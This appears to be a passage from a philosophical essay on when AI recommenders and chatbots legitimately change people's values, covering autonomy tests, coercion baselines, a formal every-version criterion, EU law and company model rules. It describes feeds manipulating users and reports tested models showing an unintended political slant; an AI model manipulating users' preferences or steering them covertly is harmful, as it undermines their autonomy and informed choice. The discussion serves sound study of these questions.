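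Christman's test still relies on a counterfactual, but a smaller one than most of the baselines require. Someone has to estimate how Ana would have reacted to watching the feed change her, which is easier than working out what ten years without it would have been like. They could show her a record of what the feed did and ask how she feels about it, although she may react differently now than she would have then.

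The test has two limits for a value learner. It can show that a preference isn't Ana's own without showing what she should have wanted instead, so the learner could treat the 12 as unreliable without being able to determine whether to serve 8. It also allows for unusual tastes. Christman notes that for any supposed threat to autonomy, we can imagine a person who autonomously wants her choices formed that way. Ana could decide to let a chatbot choose her interests for a year, and on his view the resulting interests might be entirely hers.

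Nora Ammann applies similar ideas to AI in *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*. Ammann calls a change in someone's values legitimate if it came about in an acceptable way. The word comes from political philosophy, where a government can be legitimate because of how it gained power, whether or not its policies are good.

Ammann gives three examples of people who come to love jazz. Daniel is bored by it but suspects he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening closely and going to concerts. Elsa joins a cult that uses psychological pressure and drugs to make its members love jazz. Finley has no opinion about jazz until a recommender starts showing videos about it, and within a few weeks is obsessed. All three end up with the same taste, so the difference between Daniel and Elsa must lie in how they acquired it. Ammann suggests that this difference depends on how far the person directed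 the change and whether they could have slowed, stopped or reversed it. Daniel could have stopped at any time, while the cult prevented Elsa from doing so. Finley's case falls in between, because nobody forced the videos on Finley but the recommender may have made it harder to step back and reflect.

Ana's case is close to Finley's. She chose to join the feed and could have left, but she didn't set out to become someone who wants 12 political items a day.

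Judging changes by their process alone rules out some that would have excellent results. Ammann accepts that it would be illegitimate to press a button that made everyone in the world peaceful, unless the button somehow involved each person in the decision. One could also object that some worthwhile changes can't be interrupted safely, just as it can be dangerous to stop partway across a rope bridge. Ammann offers the account as a starting point and expects hard cases in parenting and education to test it.

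Ammann's main claim is that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in values nor prevent legitimate ones. The second requirement rules out lock-in, such as holding Ana to her 2015 answer.

### What would have happened, or what ought to have happened

The do-nothing policy measures a system against what would have happened without it. Robert Nozick had trouble with that kind of comparison when he tried to define coercion in 1969. Unlike offers, threats usually coerce people, and they make someone who refuses worse off than some baseline. Nozick described the baseline as the normal or expected course of events, but "expected" can mean either what we predict or what we are entitled to.

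His best-known example separates the two meanings. A slave owner beats an enslaved man every day. One day the owner says he won't beat the man if he does a certain task. This is an offer when compared with what usually happens, because refusing leaves the man no worse off than on any other day. But it is a threat when compared with what ought to happen, because nobody should be beating him at all.

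Nozick's solution was whichever baseline the recipient of the proposal prefers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on coercion describes two alternatives. Michael Gorr would let the recipient's preferences decide in every case, but people can prefer almost anything. A customer would prefer free electricity, so an ordinary warning about an unpaid bill would count as coercion. Alan Wertheimer uses a moral baseline. On his view, a proposal coerces someone if it would leave her worse off than she ought to be and gives her no reasonable choice but to accept.

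Imagine that Ana's feed has spent years showing her whatever makes her angriest, and the company now offers a calmer version if she lets it track her on other sites. This is an offer compared with what the feed would otherwise do, but it looks more like a threat if the company should never have been provoking her. The do-nothing policy and natural drift both set the baseline by predicting what would otherwise happen, so anything already wrong with the predicted world becomes part of the baseline.

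Nozick's own solution is hard to apply here. The enslaved man would clearly prefer a life without beatings. But if a feed has distorted Ana's preferences, it may also have distorted her preference between baselines.

### Judging the system's conduct

Some researchers would judge what the system does instead of asking what Ana would otherwise have wanted. Kanwal and Tran set conditions on how preferences develop. These include that the person should endorse the changes on reflection, that the changes should rest on accurate beliefs, and that the system should stay within limits that prevent manipulation.

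Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that an AI system should follow standards that suit its social role and that the people it affects would negotiate and agree on. We already judge teachers this way. A history teacher who changes a pupil's politics has done nothing wrong if she taught accurately and let the class argue, and we don't need to know what the pupil would have thought without her. Similarly, we could ask whether Ana's feed checked its stories and avoided choosing them for their power to enrage, as a good news editor would.

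This avoids most of the counterfactuals that caused trouble for the baselines, but it leaves more undecided. A good editor could show Ana 8 political items or 12, so a learner that has to pick a number will still need somebody's judgement. The people who negotiate the standards will also bring their own preferences.

### Asking every version of the person

Carroll and colleagues propose a test that judges outcomes and doesn't require anyone to decide which influences are legitimate. A policy π passes if every version of the person would score it at least as high as the system's absence:

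EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ

As before, θ is a state of mind, R_θ is the reward function that goes with it, and π_noop is the do-nothing policy. EU_θ(π) is the total score that the version of the person in state θ would expect to give to everything that happens under π:

EU_θ(π) = E_π[Σₜ R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)]

If several policies pass, the system should choose one that can't be improved for any version of the person without making things worse for another. The test allows influence, as long as nobody the person could become would regret having the system. A good tutor might pass. If Ana would be glad of lessons on council budgets both before and after taking them, it doesn't matter that they changed her.

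But a single dissenting version of a person is enough to block a policy. The original Bob vetoes any policy that includes a conspiracy theory, and the tired Diana vetoes the trainer's nudge to exercise, even though her energetic self would thank the trainer for it. In both examples, the only policy that passes is to do nothing.

Carroll and colleagues count every state of mind that some policy could produce, so the versions of a person who hold a veto include some who may never exist. A feed that corrected popular rumours might please Bob as he is and still fail, because the conspiracy theorist he could have become would hate it.

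The test also needs a do-nothing baseline, so Nozick's difficulty applies to it. Suppose two versions of Ana, one from before she joined the feed and one from today, score a mildly harmful feed against two meanings of "off".

| Version of Ana | This feed | Off, and nothing replaces it | Off, and she moves to an angrier rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before joining | −2 | 0 | −6 |
| Today | 3 | 0 | 1 |

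The feed fails if nothing would replace it, because the earlier Ana prefers its absence. If she would move to an angrier rival, both versions of her prefer the feed and it passes, even though it behaves the same way in both cases. The worse the alternatives become, the more harm a system can do and still pass. A system will also pass more easily if people can't bear to lose it.

Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the test is conservative. They suggest that if no action is clearly good for every version of a person, developers should ask whether to build the system at all. Otherwise, somebody has to decide which kinds of influence are acceptable and risk being wrong.

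### Preferences about changing

One way to allow more influence is to ask people how they are willing to change. Ana might welcome becoming more interested in politics because of what her friends tell her, but object to a feed that had the same effect by making her angry. Philosophers call such attitudes second-order desires, such as a smoker's wish that she didn't crave cigarettes.

Carroll and colleagues' model can't express these preferences directly because its reward functions score what happens, not changes from one state of mind to another. They suggest that scoring those changes might capture legitimacy and personal autonomy more clearly.

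This could separate Bob's case from Diana's, which are otherwise mathematically identical. Suppose the tired Diana gives 150 points to becoming someone who exercises, while the original Bob gives −500 to becoming a conspiracy theorist. Over a single step, the tired Diana scores the nudge at −100 + 150 = 50, compared with 10 for being left alone. The energetic Diana already preferred the nudge, so both versions now prefer it and it passes the every-version test. The original Bob's score for his first conspiracy theory falls from −100 to −600, so he still rejects it, by a wider margin.

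The designer still has to find out what these numbers are, and people may not have thought about them. A system can also change people's preferences about being changed. Elsa's cult presumably taught her to welcome its methods, and a feed that made Ana admire anger would make her less likely to object to becoming angrier.

### Rules already in force

Lawmakers have had to write rules while philosophers still disagree. Since 2 February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to impair people's ability to make an informed decision, causing them to take "a decision that they would not have otherwise taken".

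That phrase is a counterfactual, but changing someone's decision isn't enough to break the law. The system must also have used one of the listed techniques, appreciably impaired the person's ability to decide, and caused significant harm or been reasonably likely to do so. According to the Act's introduction, ordinary, lawful advertising practices should not count as harmful manipulation. So the law permits some influence, even when it changes a decision.

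The European Commission's guidelines, published in February 2025, distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion, which is open about its aims and lets people weigh the information for themselves. In one example, a therapy chatbot uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. The guidelines place it outside the ban because quitting is unlikely to cause significant harm, even if it is unpleasant. The chatbot would be harder to justify under Ammann's account, since its users can't steer a process they don't notice.

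The Act doesn't define "otherwise", which could matter in a case like the bypass vote. Each company could argue that its users would have made the same decision anyway, because a rival's assistant had the same slant. The ban probably wouldn't apply to Ana's feed either. Moving someone from 8 political items to 12 over ten years is hard to trace to a particular technique, and even harder to call significant harm.

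The EU's Digital Services Act instead gives people a choice. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must offer at least one version of each recommender that does not rely on profiling, which means using personal data to predict things such as a person's interests. Nobody has to prove that the profiled version changed anyone's mind. Ana can switch versions and see what happens, which gives her some of the control that Ammann considers important.

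But a feed without profiling still influences people. A platform could show everyone the most popular posts in the country, and those would be popular partly because other people's profiled feeds had promoted them. Turning the ranking off may also do little to reverse changes that have already happened, as the experiment on X showed.

OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, says a model should not steer users towards an agenda of its own, whether by manipulating them or by leaving out relevant facts. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, says they should protect people's ability to reach their own conclusions by their own reasoning. It describes influence that Claude would not be comfortable disclosing as a sign that something has gone wrong, and says that when someone relies on Claude, it matters whether they would endorse that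 reliance on reflection. That is close to Christman's test, but applied as the influence happens instead of years later.

These company rules set standards for how a model may influence users, but none requires it to avoid influencing them or requires their judgement to be uninfluenced. How well models follow the rules is a separate question. A rule against hidden aims does not cover a slant that nobody intended, which the models that Tsirtsis and colleagues tested seem to have.

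### Who judges what is legitimate

All these standards rely on someone to judge whether Ana's reflection was free enough, whether a technique was manipulative, or what a good news editor would do. Those people have also used search engines, feeds and chatbots. If influence made Ana's judgement suspect, it should make theirs suspect too, and the same applies to anyone who checks their work.

Philosophers discussed this regress long before AI. If a desire is a person's own only when she endorses it on reflection, her reflection must also be her own, which seems to require a further endorsement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on autonomy notes that oppression can distort someone's view of her desires as much as the desires themselves. Philosophers usually respond by adding conditions on the reflection, as Christman does. But he acknowledges that conditioning could be strong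 enough to persist even after the person learns where her preference came from, so he doesn't rely on her approval alone.

Some philosophers extend this doubt to evolution, arguing that we should trust our values less because evolution shaped them for reasons unrelated to whether they are correct. *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) examines what such arguments mean for AI. If a suspicious origin were enough to disqualify a value, we would have to reject nearly all values, including those people held before computers.

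AI may also change the terms in which people judge it. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that deployed systems alter what words such as "honesty" and "fairness" mean in practice. Before machines wrote fluent text, for example, hardly anyone had to ask whether it was honest to leave readers unsure if a person had written something. The paper adds that collecting new preference data may not help, because people will express their preferences in the old vocabulary. The meanings of "manipulation" and "informed" could shift in the same way, so people applying a rule might come to accept more even if its wording stayed the same.

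The regress defeats any standard that requires an uninfluenced judge, because none exists. It is a much weaker objection to a standard that requires judges who are good enough and whose faults differ. Suppose 11 people vote on whether a piece of influence was legitimate, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the majority will be wrong only about 1.2% of the time. If all their errors come from the same chatbot, they will be wrong together 20% of the time, and adding more judges won't help.

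So the regress is more serious the more the judges have in common with one another and with the system they are judging. People from different countries, generations and professions have had different upbringings and read different newspapers, and some of them have barely used AI. Each may be biased, but they can catch one another's errors as long as their biases don't all come from the same source.

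Some questions about legitimacy also depend less on anyone's values. It is largely a matter of record whether the feed told Ana why it chose a story, whether its claims were true, and whether she could turn it off. The people who chose these questions were themselves influenced, but they can't easily change the answers.

The regress therefore doesn't undermine the clearest verdicts. Judges with very different histories would agree that Elsa's cult wronged her, and only an extraordinary amount of shared influence could change that. They are much less reliable on slow changes in what seems normal. If a panel of regular feed users sees nothing odd in wanting 12 political items a day, they may be right, or their own feeds may have accustomed them to about that many.
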